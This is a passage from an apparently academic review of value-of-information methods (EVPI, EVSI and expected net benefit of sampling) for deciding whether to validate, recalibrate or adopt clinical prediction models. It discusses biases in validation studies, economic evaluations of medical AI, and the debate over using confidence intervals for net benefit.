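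The researchers also divided all the GUSTO-I patients into two random halves and varied the size of each sample from 680 to 20,415. When the two samples were equal in size, the validation part was larger for net benefit, the c-statistic and the Brier score, and the two parts were about equal for the calibration measures.

### Why a share of variance is not a value

Variance matters to a decision only if it could change the choice, so these percentages alone can't show where to spend money. More validation could reduce 74% of the uncertainty at the 10% threshold, but the model's estimated gain there is more than three standard errors above zero, so a larger validation study would almost certainly confirm what the panel already believes. Applying the unit normal loss formula to the ordinary validation interval gives an EVPI of about 0.04 true positives per 100,000 patients.

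At the 2% threshold, the validation sample contributes only 42% of the variance, but the estimated gain is close to zero. The same formula gives an EVPI of about 5 per 100,000, roughly a hundred times as much. A panel that allocated validation money by share of variance would therefore spend it where it was worth least.

The model's share of the variance in net benefit is also a poor measure of what a new model would be worth. With a validation sample of a million patients, the validation part would nearly vanish and the model's share would approach 100%, even if the correct model would hardly improve on the present one. The model's share can also fall while its part of the uncertainty grows. Between the 2% and 10% thresholds, the standard deviation of the model's part rises from 0.9 to 2.6 true positives per 1,000 patients, but its share of the variance falls from 58% to 26% because the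 validation part rises even faster.

The two methods are still useful together. A panel can begin with the validation and development EVPIs, which show whether there is much to gain from testing the model or improving it. If both are negligible, the variance shares don't matter for the treatment decision. If both are substantial, the panel can compare the EVSI of a validation study with that of a development study at the same cost. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) suggests using the development EVSI this way to decide whether further development or validation should come first.

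The decomposition is most helpful for purposes that net benefit leaves out, such as telling patients their risks. A panel with such a purpose can use the absolute variances to see whether the uncertainty in calibration is large, and the shares of variance to see which sample to enlarge. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that researchers have developed separate value-of-information methods for model development and validation, and call a joint version the natural next step.

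### A fixed product or the process behind it

Whether to count the model's part depends on what a validation study is meant to evaluate. One view is that it evaluates a product, because the hospital will install one formula, and that formula's predictions will affect its patients, not those of other formulas the developers might have produced. Validation EVPI is based on this view. When Sadatsafavi and colleagues introduced it, they explained that an analyst can find out whether a given model does better than the default strategies without knowing the correct model.

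On the other view, a validation study should also assess the process that produced the formula, because a different sample might have led to a different formula. The November 2026 paper supports this by pointing to current practice. Reviewers distrust models built on small samples even when the published results look good, and they ask how developers built a model, which they would have no reason to do if only the final equation mattered. Popular models also go through several versions, so a panel that adopts one may soon face another that performs differently, and reversing an adoption is costly.

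*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how uncertain one person's predicted risk can be when a model is developed on a small sample. It compares a heart attack model built on all 40,830 GUSTO-I patients with another built on 500. For one patient, the model built on 500 patients predicted a 24% risk of death, but refitting it to bootstrap samples gave a 95% range from about 8% to 58%. Developers' modelling choices can also make individual predictions unstable. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found that different ways of modelling the same English patient records could change whether as many as 3.8 million people would qualify for statins, and that the usual performance measures did not reveal this instability. The differences depended mainly on whether the model allowed for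 the trend in cardiovascular disease over time.

The product view seems right for deciding whether to use a particular formula. If the developers' small sample gave them a poor formula, its errors will lower the net benefit in the validation study. Widening the interval to allow for other possible formulas makes it cover models that nobody will install. For example, the slope interval of 0.67 to 1.58 is of little use for judging the model on offer, whose slope in the US region is probably between 0.91 and 1.34.

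The process view is better suited to deciding what research to do next and to judging a model before there is much validation evidence. It is also useful for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics. A validation study may include too few of these patients to show whether their predictions are reliable, but an unstable development process is a sign that those predictions may be unreliable. Sadatsafavi and colleagues regard the two views as complementary.

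### Recalibrating instead of testing further

An analyst can also update an existing model, which can take less data than rebuilding it. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, lists the possible updates in increasing order of the data they need: adjusting the intercept, adjusting the intercept and slope together, re-estimating some or all of the coefficients, and adding new predictors. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* advises that if a model ranks new patients well but its predictions are too high or too low, simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as a fuller revision.

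Recalibration can make local data valuable even when validation EVPI is close to zero. For example, the weaker model in the earlier table of calibration errors, with an intercept of +1, was so much worse than treating everyone that more data would be unlikely to change a panel's decision to reject it. But if the panel could use the data to correct the intercept, the model would gain 7 true positives per 1,000 patients over treating everyone. Safari and colleagues point out that researchers often update a model on the same data they use to validate it, so the development version of EVSI may be the right one for many validation studies.

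A small correction may not require a new study. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, the effects of established risk factors are similar across populations, so analysts can keep a model's coefficients and reset its baseline risk. One method uses current disease rates and average risk factor values from the target population, which a health service may already have.

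More extensive updates to a model require more patients. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of a model with three predictors of foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Updating it would take at least 453 patients, of whom about 27 would develop an ulcer, and precise predictions for individuals could take more. Riley, Collins and colleagues treat updating a model much like developing a new one, so the analyst should make a new estimate of the uncertainty in the updated predictions.

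Simple recalibration cannot fix every fault. In the example with four groups, the model ranks group B above group C. Changing the intercept, or changing the slope while keeping it positive, does not alter that order, so neither adjustment would lead doctors to treat C but not B. Reversing the order would require new coefficients or another predictor.

Recalibration can also correct the wrong thing. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model before finding out why its predictions are off. They imagine a model from hospital A that predicts cancer recurrence but is poorly calibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If B's assessments are the unusual ones, most other hospitals should use the original model rather than B's recalibrated version. If B is about to adopt A's methods,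 the original is better for B too.

Knowing why a model performs poorly can also spare other hospitals a validation study. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in new groups of patients. One likely reason is that its developers asked every man about family history, while clinics tended to record only the more serious cases, so a recorded family history indicated a higher risk in clinics than in the original study. Any hospital can check how its staff record family history without waiting for patient outcomes. The researchers consider it infeasible to validate a sepsis model separately at each of the roughly 5,000 US hospitals with an intensive care unit, which often has fewer than five beds.

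They accept that finding the cause takes expertise and good data, which a hospital may not have, and that even a partial explanation can help. If a hospital's records show that the model has underestimated risk for several years and nobody knows why, recalibrating it is probably safer than continuing to use predictions that are known to be too low. The hospital would then need to keep checking the recalibrated predictions, because an unidentified cause could disappear without warning.

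## Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

The calculations so far assume that the new data are a random sample of the target population and that every recorded outcome is correct, whether a hospital uses the data to test a model or to recalibrate it. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they count only the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of patients. Quadrupling a study's size halves its sampling error. But if a study's methods inflate its estimate of sensitivity by 10 percentage points, enrolling 50,000 patients instead of 500 will not reduce that error.

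### Patients who differ from the target population

Researchers tend to validate models on patients whose outcomes are easy to establish. For ovarian tumours, these are women who had surgery, because a pathologist examined the tumour afterwards. The comparison with ADNEX showed that the RMI score is much more likely to look useful when researchers include women managed without surgery. A study of surgical patients, however large, could mislead a clinic that wants to use RMI for every woman with a tumour.

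An unusual mix of patients can also make a model look better than it is. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, examined a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Its c-statistic was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients, although fewer than 5% of the patients were Black and models usually do worse in small groups. They then matched each Black patient with one or two similar White patients. The c-statistic among these White patients was 0.88 or 0.89.

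Biases in the data, such as unequal access to care, may have inflated the model's apparent performance in Black patients. The evidence is indirect. Matching closed less than half of the performance gap, and the remaining difference lost statistical significance partly because the matched samples were small. The result still shows that a high c-statistic in one group may reflect which patients are in the data.

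An analyst can check whether the study's patients differ from the target population by comparing the two groups on age, other illnesses and how they reached the clinic. If reweighting the study's patients to resemble the target population noticeably changes the net benefit, the difference in patient mix is affecting the estimate. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of patients the study left out altogether.

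### Outcomes that the records miss

Hospitals often look harder for a disease in patients whom a model has flagged. A study in such hospitals can have a high computed EVSI and still lead to the wrong decision, as the invented model shows. Its threshold is 10%, its specificity is 60%, and the prevalence of the disease is 19%. If the panel thinks there is a 75% chance that the model's sensitivity is 60% and a 25% chance that it is 90%, the model's expected net benefit is 92 per 1,000 patients. Treating everyone gives 100, so the panel should do that instead.

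A study of several thousand patients would normally establish which sensitivity is right. If the sensitivity is 90%, the panel would switch to the model and gain 35 per 1,000, so the computed EVSI is about 25% of 35, or nearly 9 per 1,000.

But suppose that only a scan can confirm the disease, and doctors scan every flagged patient but few of the others. The records then include all the cases among flagged patients and only one in six of the rest. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the study will find the following:

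| Per 1,000 patients | Truth | Study's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the disease | 114 | 114 |
| Unflagged patients with the disease | 76 | 13 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Net benefit of using the model | 78 | 78 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 100 | 30 |

The panel would conclude that the sensitivity is 90% and switch to the model. It would also switch if the sensitivity really were 90%, because the records would then show 98%. The panel therefore switches in either case, and patients lose an average of about 8 true positives per 1,000 instead of gaining nearly 9. Recruiting more patients would make the panel more confident without correcting the error.

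The recorded outcome rate is 127 cases per 1,000 patients, but the true rate is 190. A panel that knew the prevalence from a disease registry would notice the shortfall. It could then scan a random sample of unflagged patients, which would reveal the missing cases.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

Many models predict what will happen to a patient without treatment, so that doctors can decide whether to treat. If patients in the validation study receive the treatment and it works, some of the predicted events never happen.

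Suppose that the invented model really has a sensitivity of 90%. It flags 495 of every 1,000 patients, and 171 of them would have the outcome without treatment. If doctors treat all 495 and the treatment prevents 80% of the events, only 34 of those 171 will have the outcome. The study will count the other 137 as false positives because treatment prevented their events, and the model's net benefit will appear to be −17 per 1,000 instead of 135. Treating no one, which has a net benefit of 0, will look like the best strategy.

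Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated this problem with a correct model. Without treatment, 20% of patients would have had the outcome. Half the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of it.

| Who received treatment | Observed-to-expected ratio | c-statistic | c-statistic after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
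| No one (true performance) | 1.00 | 0.67 | |
| A random half | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Mostly higher-risk patients | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone with a risk above 18% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The last column shows a common correction, inverse probability weighting. The analyst estimates each patient's chance of receiving treatment, removes the treated patients, and gives more weight to the untreated patients who resemble them. This fails when doctors follow a strict treatment threshold, because hardly any high-risk patients are left untreated to represent the treated ones. It can also increase the error if doctors chose whom to treat using information missing from the data. In the most extreme simulation of this kind, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.76 without any correction and 0.38 after weighting.

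Strict thresholds are common in practice. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, give the example of hospitals that offer extra support after discharge to every patient above a set risk score. A hospital could evaluate a model there by pausing the programme, which is disruptive, or by using the control group of a randomised trial. Chen and colleagues also developed a way to include the trial's treated patients by weighting them according to how likely they were to have had the outcome without treatment.

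An analyst can check for the problem by counting the patients who started treatment between the prediction and the outcome. Pajouheshnia and colleagues note that very few validation studies of cardiovascular models report this number, so new statin prescriptions may explain some of the overestimation in those studies. Correcting for a treatment is not appropriate, however, if the target population will also receive it as part of usual care, because the results should then include its effect.

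Treatment can also be part of the outcome. Many COVID-19 models, including ISARIC 4C, predict death or admission to critical care. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that such a model gives high risks both to patients close to death and to those doctors would already have prioritised for a critical care bed. A hospital with fewer beds might record fewer outcomes even if its patients were just as ill.

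### Change between the study and its use

A validation study describes past patients, but the panel's decision affects future ones. New treatments, different referral patterns or a new laboratory test can change a model's performance in the meantime.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* tested two IVF models on new patients and found calibration slopes of 0.74 and 0.68, which means the models' predictions were too extreme. The sample was large enough to give the first slope a 95% interval of only 0.72 to 0.76. That interval applies to the women in the study, and the slope could be quite different for women who start treatment several years later.

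In the imagined London study of 522 patients with COVID-19, the standard error of the observed-to-expected ratio would be about 5%. Suppose the true ratio typically shifts by about 10% before the panel's decision takes effect. The combined error is then √(5² + 10²), or 11.2%. Doubling the study to 1,044 patients would reduce this only to 10.6%. Two smaller studies a year apart would probably be more useful, because the second would show whether the ratio had changed.

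An analyst can look for drift in existing data by calculating the observed-to-expected ratio for each year. Many hospitals have no initial calibration result to compare these ratios with. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models that had reached clinical use, found calibration assessments for only about a third of them.

### A threshold that patients would not choose

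Even perfect data on a model's performance would not show whether the panel had chosen the right threshold. In the pilot sample of 500 heart attack patients, the model was better than treating everyone when the threshold was 2%. At that threshold, sparing 147 survivors an unnecessary treatment counted as much as 3 true positives, which outweighed the 2 deaths the model missed.

Suppose that most patients would accept 99 unnecessary treatments for one correct one, which implies a threshold of 1%, but doctors continue to use 2%. At 1%, sparing the 147 survivors treatment is worth only 1.5 true positives, less than the 2 deaths missed, so these patients would be better off if doctors treated everyone. Treating everyone becomes the better choice once patients would accept more than about 73 unnecessary treatments for one correct one. A larger validation study would estimate the missed deaths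 more precisely, but it would not measure patients' preferences.

If the recommendation changes within the range of thresholds that patients and doctors consider reasonable, asking patients about their preferences may be worth more than further validation. Doctors could also tell each patient the predicted risk and let the patient decide, though this requires good calibration across the whole range of risks.

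### Putting bias into the calculation

An analyst who suspects a bias but does not know its size can include a probability distribution for it in the calculation. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes the basic step, which is to replace an uncertain quantity X with X + d, where d is the bias. The mean of d reflects the expected direction of the bias, and its variance reflects the analyst's uncertainty about its size.

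Suppose a planned study uses hospital records to evaluate the heart attack model at a 2% threshold. Patients with a low predicted risk go home early, so the records may omit some of their deaths. The table gives approximate values under the flat prior, in true positives per 100,000 decisions.

| Deaths among unflagged patients | 1,000 new patients | Unlimited patients |
|---|---|---|
| Records include all of them | 101 | 125 |
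| Records include half, and the panel knows this | 85 | 125 |
| Records include all or half, with equal probability, and the panel allows for both | 83 | 103 |
| Records include half, but the panel believes they include all | 44 | 47 |

If the panel knows how incomplete the records are, it can make up for the missing deaths by adding more patients. If it is unsure how incomplete they are, even unlimited records are worth only about as much as 1,000 patients with complete follow-up, and it would do better to find out what happened to a sample of the patients who went home. If the panel wrongly assumes the records are complete, adding patients achieves almost nothing.

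*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) suggests estimating the distribution of the bias by studying treatments known to have no effect. Any effect an observational study finds for them must be bias or chance, so the results of many such studies show how large the bias tends to be. For prediction models, a similar approach would be to compare routine records with careful follow-up at several hospitals.

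If there is no basis for choosing a distribution for the bias, the analyst can calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the decision. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* develops this approach for comparisons of several treatments. In the pilot sample, the model missed 2 recorded deaths, and it would stop being the best strategy if the true number were more than 3. The recommendation would reverse if the records omitted more than a third of the deaths among unflagged patients. A doctor may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

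Analysts can also simulate missing data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* uses a trial of two chemotherapy treatments in which half the patients have no recorded outcome. It assumes that the chance of a missing outcome depends only on recorded characteristics, such as age, so researchers can fill in the missing outcomes without bias. With 1,000 patients, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) was about 10% lower than with complete data. The usual adjustment would double the sample to 2,000, but matching the EVSI of the complete 1,000-patient trial took about 2,450 patients.

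When the chance of a missing outcome also depended on the outcome itself, the EVSI was 19% lower. This probably understates the danger, because the researchers estimated the EVSI by fitting a regression to simulations in which they knew the truth, which in effect lets the decision maker correct for the bias. A real panel that did not know why outcomes were missing could accept the biased result without correcting it.

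Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, extended the method to confounding. This occurs when patients who receive a treatment differ from those who do not in ways that also affect the outcome. Their method has four steps:

1. For each draw from the prior, simulate a randomised trial.
2. Remove patients so that the groups differ, for example by dropping older patients from the treated group and younger ones from the comparison group.
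3. Weight the remaining patients to restore the balance.
4. Fit a regression that predicts net benefit from the weighted results, and calculate the EVSI from it.

In the chemotherapy example, an observational study needed about 2,250 patients to be worth as much as a trial of 1,000. A standard rule based on the weights gave 1,792, which was too few. But the weights correct only for differences recorded in the data. If doctors had based their choices on unrecorded frailty, the resulting bias would remain at any sample size.

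Benetti and colleagues designed the method for comparing treatments, so it does not directly give the value of validating a model. It would suit comparing hospitals that adopted a tool with those that did not. Similar weighting could help plan a validation study in which some patients will receive treatment.

### Using a set of priors instead of one

Adding a distribution for bias still requires the panel to commit to one prior. The panel could instead report the range of values across every prior that the evidence allows. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, the decision maker compares this range with the smallest worthwhile gain.

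The paper's example compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Combining three interpretations of the evidence on the treatment's effect with two sources for baseline risk and two for hospital mortality gives 12 possible priors. The EVPI was £329 per patient under the prior an analyst might ordinarily have chosen, and ranged from £84 to £514 across all 12. If research had to be worth at least £50 per patient, it would qualify under every prior, but under none if the threshold were £800. At a threshold of £250, the answer would depend on the prior, although the £329 figure alone would have clearly favoured research.

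A mixture of two priors that favoured different treatments gave the highest value of information, above the £349 maximum for the 12 individual priors. The treatments tied under this mixture, and information is worth most when the choice is that close. An analyst who checks only a few separate scenarios can therefore underestimate the maximum value of information.

For the heart attack model at a 2% threshold, the two priors used earlier give EVPIs equivalent to about 400 and 1,004 true positives a year. Using the model is the better choice under both priors, so no mixture of them gives an EVPI above 1,004. If the panel would consider a study only for a possible gain of at least 700 true positives a year, whether to consider one depends on the prior, and choosing a sample size would be premature. The developers' data could help decide between the two priors without a new study.

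In the chemotherapy example, the best treatment to use now also depended on which prior in the set was used. A panel in that position needs a rule for choosing, such as picking the strategy with the best worst-case expected result across the priors. Under this rule, perfect information was worth £189 per patient.

The cautious value can lie above the whole range. Suppose there are two possible situations and two strategies, each of which gains 1 in a different situation and loses 1 in the other. Nothing is known about which situation holds. No single prior gives an EVPI above 1. But a cautious panel expects to lose 1 whichever strategy it picks, and to gain 1 if it knows which situation holds, so the information is worth 2 to it.

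The method still depends on judgement about which priors to include. Too narrow a set will hide real disagreement, and too wide a set will produce a range of little use.

### What only an impact study can show

Net benefit assumes that staff treat the patients whom the model flags and do not treat the others. In the invented example, the model's advantage of 35 true positives per 1,000 over treating everyone comes entirely from not treating the patients it doesn't flag. If doctors treated a random half of those patients anyway, the advantage would fall to 17.5. A validation study based on past records cannot show how doctors will respond to the model.

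The HEART score combines a patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and a blood test to identify people with chest pain who are unlikely to have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event. Several studies had validated the score before Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017) ran the trial reported in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain in the Emergency Department*. Nine Dutch hospitals switched from usual care to the score in random order, and 3,648 patients took part.

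The score was safe, since serious cardiac events within six weeks were no more common than under usual care. But early discharges, repeat visits and readmissions did not change significantly, so the trial did not show the savings the score was meant to bring. One reason was that doctors hesitated to send low-risk patients home without further tests, which a larger validation study would not have revealed.

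Staff can also misread an accurate prediction. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), blood pressure drugs often have a coefficient in prediction models with the opposite sign to their causal effect. People who take these drugs tend to have a higher risk because of the high blood pressure that led to the prescription. The coefficient can improve the prediction, but a doctor who removed the drug from the calculation to see the effect of stopping it might wrongly conclude that the patient would be safer without it. The paper proposes using one model for the patient's current risk and another for the effects of changing treatment.

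A trial that measures patients' outcomes usually has to be much larger than a validation study. Suppose the invented model replaces a policy of treating no one, and the treatment prevents a fifth of the events. If doctors follow every prediction, the event rate falls from 19% to 15.6%, and a trial would need almost 4,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors treat only half of the flagged patients, the trial would need about 16,000. Trials that randomise whole hospitals generally need more patients.

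A hospital can learn about its doctors' behaviour more cheaply by showing them the predictions for a few weeks and recording what they do. This would give the panel a prior for how often doctors follow the model, though it would not show whether patients benefit. If doctors rarely follow it, the hospital would gain more from finding out why than from validating the model again.

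## Weighing a study against its cost, and using the tool now against waiting

EVSI is the gain from a study per decision. To judge whether the study is worth running, a panel also needs to know how many decisions the result will inform and how much effort the study will take. Sadatsafavi and colleagues combine these in the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). For a study of N patients,

ENBS(N) = M × EVSI(N) − W × N.

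M is the number of times doctors will make the decision while the study's result is still relevant. W is the effort of enrolling one more patient, measured in true positives so that both terms have the same units. For example, if a panel would enrol up to 100 patients to gain one true positive, W is 0.01. The study is worth running if its ENBS is above zero, and the best sample size is the one with the highest ENBS.

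This approach needs no arbitrary target, but the panel has to estimate M and W. Sadatsafavi and colleagues proposed the formula but didn't apply it to their COVID-19 example. In the formula, effort is proportional to the number of patients, but studies also take work that doesn't depend on that number, such as writing a protocol and getting access to records. The analyst can subtract this fixed effort as a lump sum.

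### The same study for a country and for one hospital

For a national panel, where M is 800,000 heart attacks a year, the earlier study of 1,000 patients (EVSI 0.00101) has an expected gain of about 806 true positives a year. If W is 0.01, the effort of the study is equivalent to 10 true positives, so the expected gain from one year of decisions is about 80 times the effort.

A hospital that treats 400 heart attacks a year would gain 0.4 true positives a year from the same study, or about 2 over five years, which is fewer than the 10 needed to justify the effort. Recruiting 1,000 patients from its own cases would also take two and a half years, so the result could inform only the second half of the five years, and the gain would fall to about 1.

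M should therefore count only the decisions made after the result. The national panel loses few decisions to recruitment, because 1,000 heart attacks happen in the United States in about half a day. Small hospitals can get some of this advantage by working together. Twenty hospitals with 400 cases a year each could recruit 1,000 patients in under seven weeks and gain about 40 true positives over five years, if the model performs similarly at all of them.

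The earlier EVSI approximation also gives the best study size. The values in the table are in true positives and cover one year of decisions in the United States.

| Effort per patient (W) | Best number of patients | Gain from the study | Effort of the study | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,800 | 970 | 50 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 860 | 130 | 730 |
| 1 | 210 | 530 | 210 | 320 |

The study is worth running in every row, even when enrolling one patient is as burdensome as losing a true positive. For large studies, the best size grows roughly with the square root of M/W, so it changes less than proportionally with M or W. Counting five years of decisions instead of one would raise the best size in the first row from 4,800 patients to about 11,000.

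### Net benefit is not money

W is hard to state because hospitals and research funders budget in money. Health economists usually express EVSI in money too, so they can subtract the study's budget directly. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that this is not possible when EVSI is expressed in net benefit. An analyst could build a full economic model to convert net benefit to money, but the model would need assumptions about patients' long-term outcomes and possibly more data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues would leave that work until an impact study has measured what resources the tool uses. They think decision curves became popular because they need only the data that researchers already use to check calibration and discrimination, and that value-of-information analysis should stay as simple.

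A break-even calculation is a useful compromise. If recruiting and following each patient costs $500, the study of 1,000 patients costs $500,000. The national panel would then pay about $620 for each true positive gained in the first year, while the single hospital would pay about $500,000 for its one true positive. If the more aggressive treatment prevents one death for every ten true positives, these figures become $6,200 and $5 million per death prevented. Most panels could decide both cases without agreeing on exactly what a true positive is worth.

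The decision is harder for the twenty hospitals, which would pay about $12,500 per true positive, or $125,000 per death prevented. Whether that is good value depends on how long the survivors live and how healthy they are. An economic model would help assess this, and would also include the price of the software and the cost of treatment, which net benefit leaves out unless the threshold already reflects them.

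Such a model needs many more inputs, and some may have no direct evidence behind them. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, modelled VC-MORS, a deep learning tool that predicts which patients in Korean intensive care units will die within six hours. They measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. They estimated that the tool would cost about $6,200 per QALY gained, well below their limit of $29,600, with an 84% probability that the cost was below that limit.

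This result depends on how many deaths the alerts prevent, which nobody had measured. Lee and colleagues assumed that a correct alert lowers a patient's risk of death by 15%, a figure from research on specialist staffing and remote monitoring in intensive care. Because the tool identifies 55% of the patients at risk, intensive care deaths fall by about 8% in the model. The paper gives the hazard ratio of 0.85 a range of 0.83 to 0.89, which excludes the possibility of no effect, but also a standard deviation of 0.17, which is wide enough to include it. False alarms have no separate cost in the model. The tool's developer, AITRICS, supplied the assumed price of about $890 per admission and is listed among the authors' affiliations. Lee and colleagues state that their figures are not direct evidence that the tool reduces deaths.

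A validation study would improve only the estimate of how many high-risk patients the tool identifies. If an analyst used this model to price the study, halving the assumed 15% would roughly halve the value of every true positive, and therefore of the study. A panel that states W in true positives openly makes one debatable judgement, whereas a panel that relies on a full model makes many, and readers may find it hard to see which of them determines the answer.

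### What economic evaluations of medical AI have found

Economic evaluations of medical AI are mostly favourable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 48 of them in *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*. About two-thirds covered diagnostic tools and a quarter covered risk prediction. The tool saved money or was cost-effective in 41 of the 46 main analyses that measured QALYs (89%). The median effects were small, a saving of $26 per patient and a gain of 0.006 QALYs, or about two days in full health.

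Zhang and colleagues found signs that these results are too optimistic. Of the 50 sets of results in the review, only 8 came from trials or impact studies, and the rest from models. Only 6 accounted for how well people follow the tool's advice, and only 3 for whether they use the tool at all. Evaluations that followed official guidance on economic methods found gains smaller by 0.010 QALYs, a difference larger than the median gain. Comparing the tool with the best alternative instead of usual care lowered its net value by an average of $665 per patient.

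*Assessing the Economic Value of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, by Hendrix, Veenstra and colleagues, gives two reasons why this value is hard to measure. It is often unclear how well a tool will perform in a different population, and hospitals may have to reorganise their work to use it, which can add to doctors' workload. A validation study addresses only the first problem.

Many studies of medical AI do not report enough to estimate the value of further research. The 2026 review *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* covers 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as scans and medical records. The review found that 144 of these studies did not assess whether the model would improve decisions, yet about 85% of those 144 claimed some value beyond better prediction. A panel considering a model from one of those 144 studies would have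 to calculate net benefit itself before it could estimate the value of a further study.

Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend assessing the likely value of AI tools for radiology while they are still being designed, using predictions that developers update as evidence arrives. They rate the evidence for this advice as low. Early assessment is probably most reliable for ruling tools out, because a tool that could not repay its price even with perfect accuracy and full use by doctors does not need validation.

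### The argument for using the best strategy now

A panel that decides to run a study still has to choose what doctors should do until the result arrives. The principle described at the start, that uncertainty should affect the decision about research but not the choice of strategy, comes from health economics. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) applied it to the choice between treatments.

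*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post by a statistician, restates the argument that a health service should pick the option with the best average result, however small its lead. The service cannot defer the choice, because carrying on as before is also a choice. Benefit that patients lose through a wrong adoption counts the same as benefit they lose through a wrong refusal, so it makes no difference which option is current practice. Requiring statistical significance would instead keep current practice in place until the evidence against it was strong.

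Vickers and colleagues made the same case for prediction models in 2023, in a second paper titled *Decision curve analysis*, which examines confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for net benefit. They imagine validating a prostate cancer model on 600 men, a quarter of whom have high-grade cancer. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 0.1674 for using the model and 0.1574 for biopsying every man. The difference is equivalent to sparing 9 men in 100 a biopsy without missing any additional cancers, but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero (p = 0.058).

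A panel that insisted on statistical significance would need a study four or five times as large at the 10% threshold and about 20 times as large at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 patients would usually not be enough. Comparing two models could take millions of patients.

By the unit normal loss formula, the EVPI in this example is only about 6 true positives per 100,000 men, while using the model gains 1,000 per 100,000. If doctors continued to biopsy everyone during a larger study, the delay would produce a net gain only if the result later applied to more than 160 times as many men as faced the decision during the study. This calculation includes only sampling error in one population, so a panel that doubts whether the model will perform as well elsewhere has a better reason to wait than the p-value.

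Vickers and colleagues would use the model even if the confidence interval included substantial harm, though they would then also call for more validation. They reason that a patient will arrive the day after the paper appears, and the doctor cannot postpone the biopsy decision until the next paper is published. They also warn that people have used calls for further research to avoid acting, most notoriously on tobacco and pollution.

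### The case for confidence intervals and caution

Vickers was once more favourable to confidence intervals. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, the 2008 paper by Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, gives a bootstrap method for calculating them and recommends reporting the interval for the difference between strategies at a few key thresholds. Researchers still use intervals as grounds for caution. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, a study of models that identify cognitive impairment in people with Parkinson's disease, found that one of six models had the highest or nearly the highest net benefit. It advised caution because that model's confidence band overlapped the other models' curves. As with the heart attack model, overlapping bands can make a result look more uncertain than it is.

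In a 2019 editorial quoted in the 2023 paper, Kerr and colleagues defended intervals, arguing that policy makers "need some quantification of uncertainty" and that intervals matter more when the current policy is to treat no one. The first point is hard to dispute, and value-of-information analysis also quantifies uncertainty. The second needs further argument, because net benefit already counts the harm a bad model would cause to people who would otherwise go untreated, at the rate the threshold implies. To accept it, the panel has to believe either that harm from acting is worse than the same harm from not acting, or that adoption is hard to undo.

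Vickers and colleagues still give some weight to statistical evidence. They would distrust a model if most of its predictors had no significant association with the outcome, or if the confidence interval for its c-statistic included 0.5, because it is easy to build a worthless model with a favourable decision curve. But a panel that accepts this needs a way to decide how far to trust a favourable curve.

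The rule is to choose the strategy with the highest expected net benefit, but a small study's estimate is not always a good guide to that expected value. If researchers test many models and publish the best performer, its estimate is probably too high. A prior can discount a favourable estimate. In the heart attack example, the flat prior removed most of the model's advantage over treating everyone. Some of the dispute over caution may therefore be about how much to discount favourable results, which a panel can do without a significance test.

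### Risk, reversal and lost research

The argument for acting on expected net benefit depends on three premises. One is that the panel is risk neutral, meaning it values an even chance of 10 true positives or none the same as 5 for certain. Glynn and Lomas (2023) explain in *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality* that economists who advise health systems usually assume this because they aim for the most health from a fixed budget. People may be averse to risk in their own health, but Glynn and Lomas doubt that this aversion carries over to decisions about a whole population.

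They also show that uncertainty about costs can count against a new technology even if the decision maker is risk neutral. If a tool sends 100 additional patients for scans, a hospital might make room by dropping scans of little value, but with 300 it might have to delay urgent ones. The harm more than triples, so a tool that is equally likely to send either number is expected to do more harm than one that always sends 200.

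The argument also assumes that nothing is lost if the panel changes its mind. Sadatsafavi and colleagues challenged this in November 2026, concluding that a guideline panel should adopt a model only if the panel is unlikely to reverse the decision soon. When a panel adopts a model, hospitals have to install it, train staff and change how they work, and the panel risks the credibility of its future recommendations. New data could force a reversal, and so could the next version of the model if it performs differently.

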